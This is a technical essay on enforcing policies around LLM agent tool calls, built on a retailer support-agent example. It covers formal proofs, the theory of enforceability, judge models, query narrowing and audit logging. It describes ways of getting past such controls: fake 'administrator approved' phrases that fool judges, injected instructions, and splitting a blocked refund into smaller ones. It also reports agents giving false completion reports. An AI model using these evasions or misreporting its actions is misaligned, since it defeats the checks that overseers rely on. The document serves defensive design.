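Only the check before each call is deterministic. A language model writes the initial permissions from the user's request, without seeing any outside content, and another model may grant new ones during the task. The retailer has only two tools and can write its permission templates by hand.

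### What a proof covers

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language whose central checks run in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs about the code, such as a proof that it enforces counts and limits correctly. In their main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report only once. The text must come from a function that removes private fields, and the address must come from a designated directory look-up.

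Agenra checks every effect against two lists of permissions, one for the user and one set by the application, and each list keeps its own count of uses. It refuses anything that no rule allows, and a matching prohibition overrides a matching permission. It counts a use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This is stricter than ToolFence and simpler to reason about, but a customer whose payment failed would need a new permission.

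Under stated assumptions, the proofs establish that no permission is used more times than it allows, that a protected argument came from the required function, and that a reviewer's approval of one exact call works at most once. They also cover policy changes, which can have unintended effects when permissions have limited uses. Shivakumar and colleagues use deletions as their example, but the same problem arises with refunds. Suppose the retailer permits one refund on O-502 and, next on the list, one on O-481. It then widens the O-502 permission to cover either order. Agenra always spends the first matching permission that has uses left, so a refund on O-481 uses up the widened permission, and a later refund on O-502 fails, although it worked before the change. The change also unintentionally allows two refunds on O-481.

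No method of choosing permissions removes this problem entirely. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the system must choose which to use up on A before B or C is requested, and either choice can be wrong. Agenra therefore checks whether each policy change would block a workflow that the old policy allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes, and the checker certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke at least one. A certified change can still be unsafe, because it may permit new actions. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two keeps every old workflow but also permits a second email.

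The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to and from Lean. They assume that developers have declared every effect of every tool, that the directory returns Alice's real address, that reviewers judge well and that calls arrive one at a time. When a batch tool performed an extra deletion that its declaration didn't list, Agenra let it through.

A proof also cannot make up for a missing rule. The policy in Agenra's first agent trials required the emailed text to be public but did not require it to come from the private report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the calls from those trials, five calls with text from another source passed. A new rule about the text's origin stopped all five, but an agent could still run the cleaning function on an attacker's text and send the result until another rule specified the function's input.

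### What blocking can enforce

Some policies are impossible to enforce with a program that can only allow or block actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which ones, starting from two older results. Schneider showed in 2000 that an *execution monitor*, a program that watches another and stops it before a violation, can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. For example, "No order receives more than €100 in refunds" is a safety property, because a violation happens at the specific refund that takes the total over €100. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not one, because however long a complaint has waited, an answer may still come.

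In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress an action, or hold it back and insert it later, as well as stop the program. These can enforce more policies than a monitor that only stops the program, because they can delay an action and release it afterwards. Ray considers a gate that must decide on each tool call before the call runs and can't undo its effect.

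Ray requires the gate never to let a violation through and never to alter a sequence of calls that complies with the policy. The main theorem is that a gate can do both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the call that would violate the policy. This assumes that the facts the gate consults are correct.

To outline the proof, first suppose that both conditions hold. The gate can then track the executed calls and refuse any call that would violate the policy. Now suppose that the policy isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden sequence in which, after every step, the calls so far could still be the start of a compliant sequence. A gate that never disturbs compliant sequences must therefore allow every call in the forbidden sequence.

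Ray illustrates this with the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate must allow or block the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a sequence that would have complied with the policy. In practice, the solution is to write a different policy that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment without an earlier confirmation". Similarly, the retailer's layer can require an intent record in the audit log before each refund, but blocking cannot guarantee an outcome record afterwards.

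The gate can't enforce any more policies by replacing one call with another. Replacing the payment with a different action changes a sequence of calls that already followed the policy, and replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the original problem unsolved. A safe replacement can still disrupt the user's work less than a refusal, which is why a gate might narrow a query instead of blocking it.

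The theory also limits how far tools can check the rules themselves. A developer might want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a mistyped rule may never fire. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and test for zero. A program can answer it when counters only rise and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. The retailer's caps no longer fit that form once the layer gives back a reserved amount after a failed payment, because this lowers a total. Agenra's refusal to return spent uses seems less harsh given that returning them would also lower a counter.

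### Where determinism ends

Suppose the retailer adds a `send_email` tool with the rule "never email personal data to an address that isn't on the approved list". The layer can look up the address, but it can't reliably tell whether the email contains personal data. A pattern can find a card number and still miss "the customer on Mill Lane whose husband has just died", which also identifies someone. A model or a person has to judge whether the email contains personal data, and will sometimes be wrong.

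FORGE lets a rule call a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The rule still works mechanically, but its guarantee depends on the classifier's answer. Ray makes the same distinction, proving the main theorem only for correct facts and then asking what a gate can achieve when a judge supplies the facts.

The judge gives each call a score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false blocks. For any tolerated miss rate there is a lowest possible false-block rate, and Ray calls the curve of these values the frontier. The frontier depends on the information available to the judge, so combining several judges or adding code around them can't get below it unless the new arrangement uses more information.

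The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge misses each violation independently with probability β, an attacker who makes H attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, that probability is about 64%.

Ray tested 23 judge models on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. A calibration method used known violations to set each blocking threshold so that the expected miss rate stayed below a target. With a 5% target, the method blocked everything, whichever judge it used. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

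These results make the judges look worse than they are. The test contained only 35 violations, and the method calibrated on half of them at a time. With 17 or 18 examples, the method can't certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect judge, and at 10% it has to choose a threshold that catches every example. The judges also saw bare instructions instead of tool calls with their context. The retailer would need many more examples of real violations before it could promise a low miss rate without blocking nearly everything.

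Attackers can also change the scores. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. Such a phrase cannot affect the €100 cap, because `decide` never reads it.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Records made without a gate are the same for both systems, so they aren't enough to predict the drawbacks of using a gate.

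Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes under each of three conditions. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. With a gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge, 4 attacks succeeded, but the gate blocked 78% of calls and task completion fell to 18.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate blocked 12% of calls and 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

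In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did. If the agent's replies vary from run to run, some of these attacks may have succeeded by chance, and repeated runs without a gate would show how many. At the retailer, an agent blocked from refunding €150 on an order may try €75 twice, which is why the rule adds up earlier refunds.

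Microsoft's toolkit uses written rules rather than a model for enforcement, and the company cites its prompt-only test in support of this choice. Written rules are also fast, and a persuasive document can't create an exception to them.

Li and colleagues argue for using a model alongside fixed rules because nobody can list in advance every step an open-ended task will need. When they stopped ToolFence's reviewing model from granting new permissions, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, fewer than the 40.1% it completed with no defence. Using a model to judge every call also did worse than combining the model with rules: 7.0% of attacks succeeded instead of 5.1%, and the running time doubled. But the reviewer can also let attacks through. On a benchmark where attackers spread their instructions over many records, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on a Qwen3-max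 agent from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining successes to the reviewer, which mistook a malicious step for a necessary one and granted too broad a permission.

The two positions suit different agents. An assistant that takes on any task its user requests will encounter steps that no written rule covers. The retailer's agent does only two things, so it gains little from a model that can widen the agent's authority. If the retailer adds a judge for emails, the judge should only be able to block a message or refer it to a member of staff, never to overrule a block. A wrong verdict would then either block a legitimate email or leave the written rules in force.

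Often the retailer can do better by removing the need to decide whether a message contains personal data. If `send_email` has no recipient argument and the layer always fills in the address from C-17's account, a message about C-17's orders can't go to a stranger.

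## Handling a data request that goes too far: refuse it or narrow it

Customer C-17 asks to see all their orders since 2019, and the agent emits `find_orders("C-17", "2019-01-01")`. The `decide` function blocks this call, although C-17 is allowed to see the last 12 months of those orders. The layer could instead change the start date to 12 months ago and run the call. Ray's theorem implies that this gives no more protection than blocking the call, but it spares the customer a needless refusal. The danger is that the agent mistakes the results for every order since 2019.

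### Adding a condition to the query

The technique is about as old as relational databases, which keep data in tables of rows and columns. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described access control for INGRES, an early database system that they were building at Berkeley. INGRES rewrites each query before running it, so that the query can return only permitted rows. In their example, Smith may see only the row about himself in a table of employees, and he tries to look up Jones's salary. In today's SQL, the usual language for database queries, he writes:

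```
SELECT salary FROM employee
WHERE name = 'Jones';
```

The system adds his permission as a further condition:

```
SELECT salary FROM employee
WHERE (name = 'Jones') AND (name = 'Smith');
```

No row has both names, so Smith gets an empty result.

To build the added condition, INGRES lists every column the query uses, including columns that appear only in its conditions, because a query for the names of everyone earning over 30,000 reveals information about salaries even though it returns only names. It then finds the user's stored permissions that cover all those columns, joins their conditions with OR, and attaches the result to the query with AND. The rest of the database can then run the query without checking permissions again. Stonebraker and Wong expected the extra processing to be negligible in most cases, since an added condition can even let the database use an index it would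 otherwise have ignored.

If the retailer's agent wrote its own SQL, its request for orders since 2019 would change in the same way. Suppose the chat takes place on 7 October 2026:

```
-- before
SELECT order_id, placed_on, total FROM orders
WHERE placed_on >= '2019-01-01';

-- after
SELECT order_id, placed_on, total FROM orders
WHERE (placed_on >= '2019-01-01')
  AND (customer = 'C-17' AND placed_on >= '2025-10-07');
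```

The agent's condition needs brackets around it because SQL evaluates AND before OR. If that condition were `total > 500 OR placed_on >= '2019-01-01'` and the layer appended its own condition with AND but left out the brackets, the query would return every customer's orders over €500.

Many databases now have this built in, as row-level security. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) describes Oracle's version, the Virtual Private Database. An administrator attaches a function to a table. Whenever someone queries the table, Oracle calls the function and appends the condition it returns, such as `owner = USER`, to the query. The function can also use facts that the database stored about the user at login, such as a customer number.

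Row-level security suits the retailer as a second check because it also covers queries that don't go through the gateway. But all of the agent's queries use the gateway's database account, so the gateway has to set the customer's identity for each one, using the verified session token. If the gateway reuses a connection from C-18's chat for C-17 without resetting the identity, the row-level rules will let C-17 see C-18's orders.

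### The answer to a smaller question

Smith gets the same empty result he would have got if the company employed nobody called Jones, so he cannot tell from it that a permission was the reason.

Narrowing is worse for averages, because the user gets a number that looks like an answer. In another of Stonebraker and Wong's examples, Adams may read salaries only in the toy department but asks for the company-wide average. The six employees in their sample table earn 18,500 on average. The modified query averages only the two in the toy department and returns 12,500. Stonebraker and Wong concede that this is "probably not what he wants".

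The wording of a query can also change the result. In another example, Jones may see the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. If he requests that list, INGRES applies his permission to both the employees' and the managers' rows, so he gets only those employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. If he drops the comparison and requests all names and salaries, he gets the full list he wanted. An agent that rephrases its queries from one chat to the next could give two customers different answers to the same question.

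Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, proposed a way to avoid such misleading answers. They call the silent approach the *Truman model*, after the film whose hero mistakes an artificial town for the real world. Under their alternative, the *non-Truman model*, the database either runs a query exactly as written or rejects it. An administrator defines *authorization views*, stored queries that describe what each user may see, and a query is valid if those views contain everything needed to answer it. Byun gives the example of a student who may see only her own grades. If she requests the average of all grades, the Truman model returns the average of her own, while the non-Truman model rejects the query. If she requests the average of her own grades, that query runs unchanged.

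A strict test also rejects queries that would do no harm. In *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, Zhang and Mendelzon give the example of employee 88, who may read progress reports from any project he or she works on. The employee works on both XP1 and XP2 and wants to know who has reported progress on both. A test that covers every possible state of the database rejects the query, because in some of those states employee 88 doesn't work on both projects. Rizvi and colleagues therefore also accept a query that is *conditionally valid*, meaning that the views are enough to answer it in every state that matches what the user can currently see.

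This more generous test requires comparing two queries across all the matching states. Zhang and Mendelzon prove that this comparison is Π₂ᵖ-complete even for simple queries that only filter and join tables, so every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. An agent that writes its own SQL would face this difficulty. The retailer's agent can only fill in two arguments of a fixed query, so its validity test only compares a name and a date.

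### Secure, sound and maximum

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, set out what a correct answer to a restricted query should look like, whatever method produces it:

- **Secure**: if two databases agree on everything the user may see, the user gets the same answer from both.
- **Sound**: every row of the answer also appears in the unrestricted answer, except that some of its values may be missing.
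- **Maximum**: the answer contains as much information as security and soundness allow.

A method that always returns nothing meets the first two criteria perfectly, which is why the third is necessary.

Their example uses a table of customers in which the policy hides some values from the user:

| Name | Age | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | 32 | 111-1111 |
| Mary | 29 | 222-2222 |
| Nick | 34 (hidden) | 333-3333 (hidden) |
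| Jack | 21 | 444-4444 |
| Mary | 30 | 555-5555 (hidden) |

The user requests everyone's name and phone number, minus those of people aged 25 or over. The correct answer lists only Jack, because Nick is 34. An existing method replaces each hidden value with a blank and treats any comparison with a blank as failing. Nick's age is hidden, so he fails the test "25 or over" and the query doesn't remove him. The answer wrongly lists both Nick and Jack, although it is secure because it would be the same whatever Nick's age. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in Oracle when its Virtual Private Database hid individual columns.

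When the query subtracts one set of rows from another, the remedy keeps a row only if it certainly qualifies, and removes it if it matches a row for someone who might be 25 or over. Nick might be 25 or over, so he is removed, and the answer is only Jack.

The maximum criterion is harder to meet. Suppose Nick's age is hidden and a query asks for everyone who is either under 30 or at least 30. Nick belongs in the answer whatever his age, so including him reveals nothing, but a method that treats comparisons with hidden values as failures leaves him out. Avoiding this would require a program to recognise conditions that are always true, and no program can do that for every condition once conditions can multiply whole numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore require security and soundness, and treat the maximum as a goal.

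They also prove that if each answer is secure on its own, users cannot learn more than their combined permissions allow, even by making many queries or combining their answers. This is because every answer is identical in the two databases, so anything the users compute from the answers is identical too. The proof does not cover attackers who also change the data.

The retailer can safely narrow a request only if the narrowed answer is sound, meaning that it may be incomplete but contains nothing false. This holds for queries where removing rows from a table can only remove rows from the answer. Database theorists call these queries *monotone*, and they include filtering a table and joining two tables. Totals, averages, counts and subtractions such as "customers who have never returned anything" aren't monotone. Neither is a request for C-17's first ever order, because removing the older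 orders would make a later one appear to be the first.

### Four requests to the support agent

When the request is for C-17's orders since 2019, the layer changes the start date to 7 October 2025, and the tool returns orders worth €610 in all. C-17 did place every order on the list since 2019, so the answer is sound. But if the agent introduces it with "Here are all your orders since 2019", the customer may conclude that the retailer has lost the older ones. The result has to include the date from which it is complete.

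C-17 asks, **"How much have I spent in total?"** The agent has no tool for totals, so it makes the same `find_orders` call as before, and the layer narrows it in the same way. The model adds up the orders it gets back and tells C-17 that the total is €610, when it is actually €4,300.

The layer can't detect this by inspecting the call, because the two calls are identical. The addition happens inside the model, after the layer has finished its work. So the layer has to attach the limits to every narrowed result, including those where they turn out not to matter:

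```
{
  "orders": [ ... ],
  "complete": false,
  "requested_from": "2019-01-01",
  "covered_from": "2025-10-07",
  "note": "Earlier orders are outside this agent's access.
           A sum of these orders is not a lifetime total."
}
```

The agent can then reply that C-17 has spent €610 since 7 October 2025 and that it can't see earlier orders, but nothing forces it to do so. The models in Santos-Grueiro's trials usually heeded explicit notices, but those notices were about withdrawn permission, not missing data. If a wrong total would do real damage, the host itself can print the coverage date under the agent's reply.

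The retailer might prefer to give C-17 the true total while still hiding the older orders. Stonebraker and Wong considered this option and showed that such aggregates can reveal individual values. Suppose a database returns any average that covers at least three people. In their sample table, the four people from Evans to the end of the alphabet have an average salary of 19,750, and the three people after Evans have an average of about 21,667. A user who obtains both averages can subtract three times the second from four times the first to get Evans's salary, 14,000.

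A tool that returned C-17's total spending since any chosen date would have the same weakness. The total since 1 May 2019 minus the total since 2 May 2019 is what C-17 spent on 1 May. Stonebraker and Wong avoided this problem by allowing an unrestricted average or total only over a whole table, with no filter conditions. For the retailer, this means a `lifetime_spend` tool that takes no dates and returns one figure for the logged-in customer.

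If the agent emits `find_orders("C-18", "2026-01-01")` in C-17's chat, the layer must refuse the call, because no part of the request is permitted. Replacing C-18 with C-17 would produce a call that passes every rule, but it would return C-17's orders, and the model might well describe them as C-18's. Adding a condition, as INGRES does, would return an empty result, which would lead the agent to report that C-18 has never ordered anything.

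Customer C-17 wants €180 back for a broken coffee machine, but the agent may refund at most €100 per order. If the layer paid €100 without telling the agent, the agent would probably tell C-17 that €180 was on its way. C-17 would be €80 short, and the refund would have used up the whole allowance for that order. Nobody would have chosen this payment, because the customer and the model both asked for €180 and a program picked €100. C-17 might prefer a replacement machine to a partial refund.

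The layer should refuse the call and let the agent offer C-17 an option, such as receiving €100 now while staff decide on the rest. If C-17 accepts, the agent submits a new call for €100, an amount that a person has now agreed to.

Oracle's row-level security also treats reads and writes differently. In Byun's example, a user who selects everything from a table sees only the rows he owns, and no message tells him that others were left out. If he tries to insert a row that belongs to Scott, Oracle rejects the command instead of changing the owner. INGRES took the riskier approach of applying query modification to updates and deletions too. A manager with rights over one department who tried to raise every salary would raise only those in that department, and might believe that all of them had been raised.

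### Narrowing a call and checking it again

Narrowing is faithful only if the call reads data without changing anything, the corrected call concerns the same person and the same kind of data, and the result is a list that can only lose rows. For the retailer, that leaves one correction, a later start date:

```
def narrow(call):
    earliest = today() - months(12)
    if (call.tool == "find_orders"
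            and call.args["from_date"] < earliest):
        return with_args(call, from_date=earliest)
    return call                       # no other correction exists

def handle(call, session):
    try:
        fixed = narrow(call)
        verdict = decide(fixed, session)   # the full rules again
    except Exception:
        verdict = "block"
    if verdict != "allow":
        return refuse(call)
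    result = run(fixed)
    if fixed != call:
        result.limits = describe(call, fixed)
    return result
```

The retailer writes each correction by hand, as it does each permission. A general instruction to "find the nearest permitted call" would eventually turn C-18 into C-17.

The corrected call goes through all of `decide` because `narrow` fixes only the date. A call for C-18's orders since 2019 breaks two rules, and would still break one after the correction. The second check also catches mistakes in `narrow`. If a developer mistypes 12 months as 120, `decide` blocks the result, so the system refuses some requests instead of leaking data. Both functions should use the same clock reading. Otherwise, a call that `narrow` corrects just before midnight can fail the check just after it.

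If the database also has row-level rules, they shouldn't be stricter than the layer's. Suppose the database silently limits results to six months while the layer's notice gives a start date 12 months back. The agent then has a false written assurance that the results are complete. The retailer can avoid this by having the layer enforce the date limit and the database check only the customer.

The audit record must include both the original call and the corrected one. Logging only the corrected call would hide the fact that an agent requests seven years of data in every chat, so nobody would investigate why. An auditor who saw only the original call could reasonably report a breach, because the log would show a read of seven years of orders that never took place.

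### What a refusal can reveal

Refusing a request can reveal the information that the access rules were meant to hide. Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2015), in *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control*, demonstrate this with two tables. The attacker can read a list of people and can add rows to a secret table, but can't read it. To find out whether Bob is in the secret table, the attacker tries to add him. If Bob is already there, the database reports a duplicate entry. Guarnieri and colleagues tried this attack by hand on six widely used database systems, including Oracle, PostgreSQL and MySQL, and it worked on all six.

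At the retailer, C-17 could persuade the agent to request a refund on order O-777, which belongs to C-18. If the layer replies "this order belongs to another customer", C-17 learns that the order exists. If it replies "no such order" only to invented numbers, C-17 could try many numbers and find out which ones are real. `decide` blocks both kinds of request, but an unknown number raises an error while someone else's order reaches the default at the end, so a developer could easily give them different messages. Both should produce the same text, for example "There is no order with that number on this account."

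When a refusal gives a reason, the order of the checks affects what it discloses. The message "Earlier refunds on this order total €60" helps the order's owner but would reveal the refunds to anyone else who received it, so the layer may mention amounts only after it has confirmed that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The refusal for C-18's order history avoids this risk if the layer compares the requested customer with the session token and never looks up whether C-18 exists.

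All these messages can be tested against Wang and colleagues' criterion of security, which requires two databases that agree on what the user may see to produce the same reply. The notice on a narrowed result passes if it states only the date limit, because that depends only on the rule and the current date. A notice that says "Eleven older orders withheld" fails, and so does one that appears only when older orders exist, since its absence would reveal that there are none. C-17 presumably knows about their own 2019 purchases, so little harm would follow here, but the same code may later be used to protect data about other people.

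The non-Truman model's test of conditional validity depends only on the query, the view definitions and the data those views already show the user, so by design a rejection reveals nothing new.

### Repairing the form of a call

A program can fix some malformed calls without giving the agent any new authority. For example, the model might write the amount as the text `"40"` where the tool requires the number 40, or name an argument `date` where the tool uses `from_date`.

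In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such repairs can help. Their system PRISM, developed at Airbnb, automatically searches for improvements to the software around a fixed model. A stronger model studies failed runs, groups them by cause, and proposes changes to the prompt or to *middleware*, the code that handles each tool call before it runs. PRISM allows middleware to silently correct malformed arguments, block a call with an error message so that the agent can retry, or block a call until an earlier step has happened.

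One test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether an agent's calls leave the tools in the right final state. The unmodified agent passed 51.0% of cases. On 600 cases not used in the search, changing only the prompt raised the pass rate by an average of 5.8 percentage points, while changing both the prompt and the middleware raised it by 14.2. The repairs were mostly simple, such as renaming an argument from `expression` to `math_expression`, converting a value to the right type or unwrapping a badly nested structure. A few lines of code fix these errors every time, whereas a model may not follow a prompt telling it to avoid them.

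The results also show why such repairs need narrow limits. When Zhao and colleagues let PRISM edit the middleware freely, the gain fell from 14.2 points to 6.5 on BFCL and from 14.9 to 4.7 on a simulated retail help desk. They warn that an unconstrained edit can change what a tool call means, and they advise people to review and test the generated code before release. All these figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether a repair ever widened an agent's authority.

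On the retail test, PRISM found a case similar to the retailer's. When customers had several orders, the model sometimes attached an item from one order to a request about another. PRISM's middleware blocks the call and returns an error naming the order the item belongs to, rather than substituting the right order itself. The agent then decides what to do next. The error reveals nothing new, because the middleware identifies the order from results the agent has already received.

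Correcting the format of a malformed value is safe if the value has only one possible reading. The text `"40"` can safely be converted to a number, but a refund amount of `"1.000"` means one thousand in German notation and one in English, and a date such as 03/04/2026 could be 3 April or 4 March. Picking one reading would mean guessing the customer's intention, so the layer should return an error and let the agent write the value again.

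The layer makes these repairs before it narrows or checks anything, so that `decide` checks the exact values that will run. Yang and colleagues' repair of shell commands has to come after the rules are applied, because it hides the command's content from them.

### Rewriting free text

An email or a note has no start date to move forward. To narrow it, something has to decide which words to remove.

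*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a system for personal agents with long-term memory. TokenWall intercepts text just before it enters the agent's memory, reaches a tool or is sent to the outside world, and allows it, rewrites it, defers it to a person or blocks it. It first applies 13 deterministic rules that cover things like passwords, private network addresses and destructive commands. Two of the rules can block text by themselves. The others only flag suspicious passages for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which runs on the user's own system and does any rewriting. Uncertain or high-impact cases go to a larger model.

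A rewrite may remove or mask risky content, but it may not add facts, widen permissions, change the user's objective or trigger further actions. If the small model proposes a rewrite that breaks these conditions, or fails to answer in time, TokenWall blocks the text. It also keeps the original unchanged as evidence. These conditions are sensible for any correction, and the retailer's change of date meets them all. A program can verify a date, but a model or a person must judge whether a rewritten paragraph still serves the user's objective.

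A comparison of ways to handle risky text, with GPT-5.5 as the judge of whether an attack could still work, shows what each one gives up:

| Treatment | Attacks made harmless | Harmless content preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of matching patterns | 40.7% | 100% |
| Rewriting by the small model | 66.7% | 100% |
| Rewriting by the larger model | 88.9% | 75.0% |
| Blocking | 100% | 0% |

A third of the attacks that the small model rewrote still succeeded. In the main test of 88 attacks, TokenWall refused 54.5% and sent 33.0% to a person, while 12.5% succeeded. These outcomes account for all the attacks, so rewriting alone made none of them harmless. Rewriting did reduce the number of cases that TokenWall referred to people and to the larger model. With rewriting, 97.4% of 38 harmless cases went through without human review.

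The retailer's two tools take a customer, a date, an order number and an amount, so there is no free text to rewrite. If the retailer adds `send_email`, a deterministic pattern-matching filter could delete card numbers from outgoing messages. But if the agent has tried to send a card number, something has already gone wrong, and the rest of the message would still go out. Holding the email for a member of staff delays it but gives them a chance to find out why the number was there.

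## Recording an action before it runs

Suppose in January an auditor finds the €40 refund for C-17's kettle and asks who allowed it. The chat ended months ago, the model has no memory of it, and the payment provider's statement shows only an amount and a date. The auditor has to rely on what the policy layer stored at the time.

### What the record has to hold

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that an agent system must meet before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on its past actions. For the refund, they translate into these fields:

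| Condition | The auditor's question | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The requested call, the call that ran, all arguments and the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to it? | Refusals, retries and approvals earlier in the chat |
| Policy checkability | Did the rules allow it? | The rule version, the facts the rules used and the verdict |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The customer from the login, the agent, and any member of staff who approved the call |
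| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the record? | Protection against later alteration |

A single missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an action complied. Suppose the retailer raised its refund limit from €50 to €100 one afternoon in June. An €80 refund that day complied only if it was made after the change, which a record without a rule version or an exact time can't show. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study that used a program to check existing agent logs against rules about sequences of actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the program's general rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

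The record must also cover calls that never ran. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or got around the check. Two refunds of €75 also look different when the record shows that a request for €150 was refused first. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) therefore gives every decision exactly one ledger entry, and the entry for a refusal names the rule the action would have broken.

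For the kettle, the two records might look like this:

```
record 88213  (intent)
  time       2026-10-07 14:02:11.480
  customer   C-17, from session token s-5521
  agent      support agent, release 41
  requested  issue_refund("O-481", 40)
  effective  issue_refund("O-481", 40)
  facts      owner C-17; refunded on order 0; refunded today 0
  decision   allow, under refund rules version 12
  approval   none required
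  key        k-7f3a91

record 88214  (outcome)
  key        k-7f3a91
  result     succeeded, provider's payment number P-9307
```

The "requested" and "effective" lines match here, but they would differ for a narrowed look-up. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also records what the agent had read before it acted and which versions of its code were running. Those fields help an investigator trace a bad refund to a hidden instruction in a delivery note or to a recent software update.

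Audit records serve a different purpose from the logs most companies already keep. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes logging as text that developers emit for debugging, at their discretion and with no promise of completeness. An audit record has the same fields every time, is protected against alteration, and exists for every decision because one component always writes it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that audit records need rules on who may read them and how long to keep them.

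Fixed fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in a synthetic log and looked for the entry recording the safety check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was right, while a query on a named field returned only the right one. The researchers wrote both the log and the queries, and a mature logging product would probably do better than their plain text search.

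Tallam also requires that an auditor be able to tell whether a record is missing or nothing happened. The retailer can partly meet this requirement by numbering its records. If the auditor finds records 88213 and 88215 but not 88214, they know to ask for the missing one.

### Why the model can't write the record

A model's own summary of each chat might be wrong, though it might be easier to read than these fields. In 26 episodes of Yang and colleagues' tests of shell commands, two models ran into a fault in how the shell interpreted certain characters. Five of those episodes ended with a false confirmation. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier study, Rubicon, which found in 30 live runs that an agent's report of a completed task can hide an action that happened twice.

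Shah and Kathrotia assign recording to the host's ordinary code because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. That code must still handle outside text carefully. In the replay study they cite, a single planted line claiming a trustworthy source defeated a simple check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The code should label the source of each result itself when the tool returns it.

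Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that the model proposed, which for the retailer is the tool call. They leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, it can contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to store it.

### Keeping secrets out of the record

Anyone who steals the audit records gets customer numbers, order numbers, amounts and login sessions in one place. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) points out that audit logs in general are sensitive and need their own limits on content, access and retention.

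The layer should remove secrets before it stores a record, because nobody may edit the record afterwards. In Tallam's design, even a correction is a new record that refers to the old one. A session token, for example, can give access to an account, so the record should contain an identifier for the session instead. A list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to delete, just as a list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones.

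Sometimes an investigator needs to check whether two refunds went to the same card without seeing the card number. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing a *keyed hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the number and a secret key. A plain hash would offer little protection, because a thief could compute the hash of every possible card number and look for a match.

Longer text can go into a separate encrypted store. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. If C-17 later asks the retailer to erase personal data, the retailer could destroy keys instead of records. Anyone who holds the key for the whole batch of events can recompute the individual keys, so the retailer would have to re-encrypt whatever it wanted to keep and then destroy the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues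 don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law.

Redaction can also go too far. Without the refund amount, nobody could check the €100 limit.

### Five steps around one refund

The order of the steps determines what survives a crash. In this outline, `check` stands for the narrowing and deciding described earlier, including the rule that any error means "block":

```
def handle(call, session):
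    fixed, verdict = check(call, session)        # 1. decide
    record = intent(call, fixed, verdict,
                    session, key=new_key())
    audit.store(record)                          # 2. store the intent
    audit.wait_until_durable(record)             # 3. wait for confirmation
    if verdict != "allow":
        return refuse(call)
    result = run(fixed, key=record.key)          # 4. run with the key
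    audit.store(outcome(record.key, result))     # 5. store the outcome
    return result
```

If step 3 raises an error, the function stops and the refund doesn't run.

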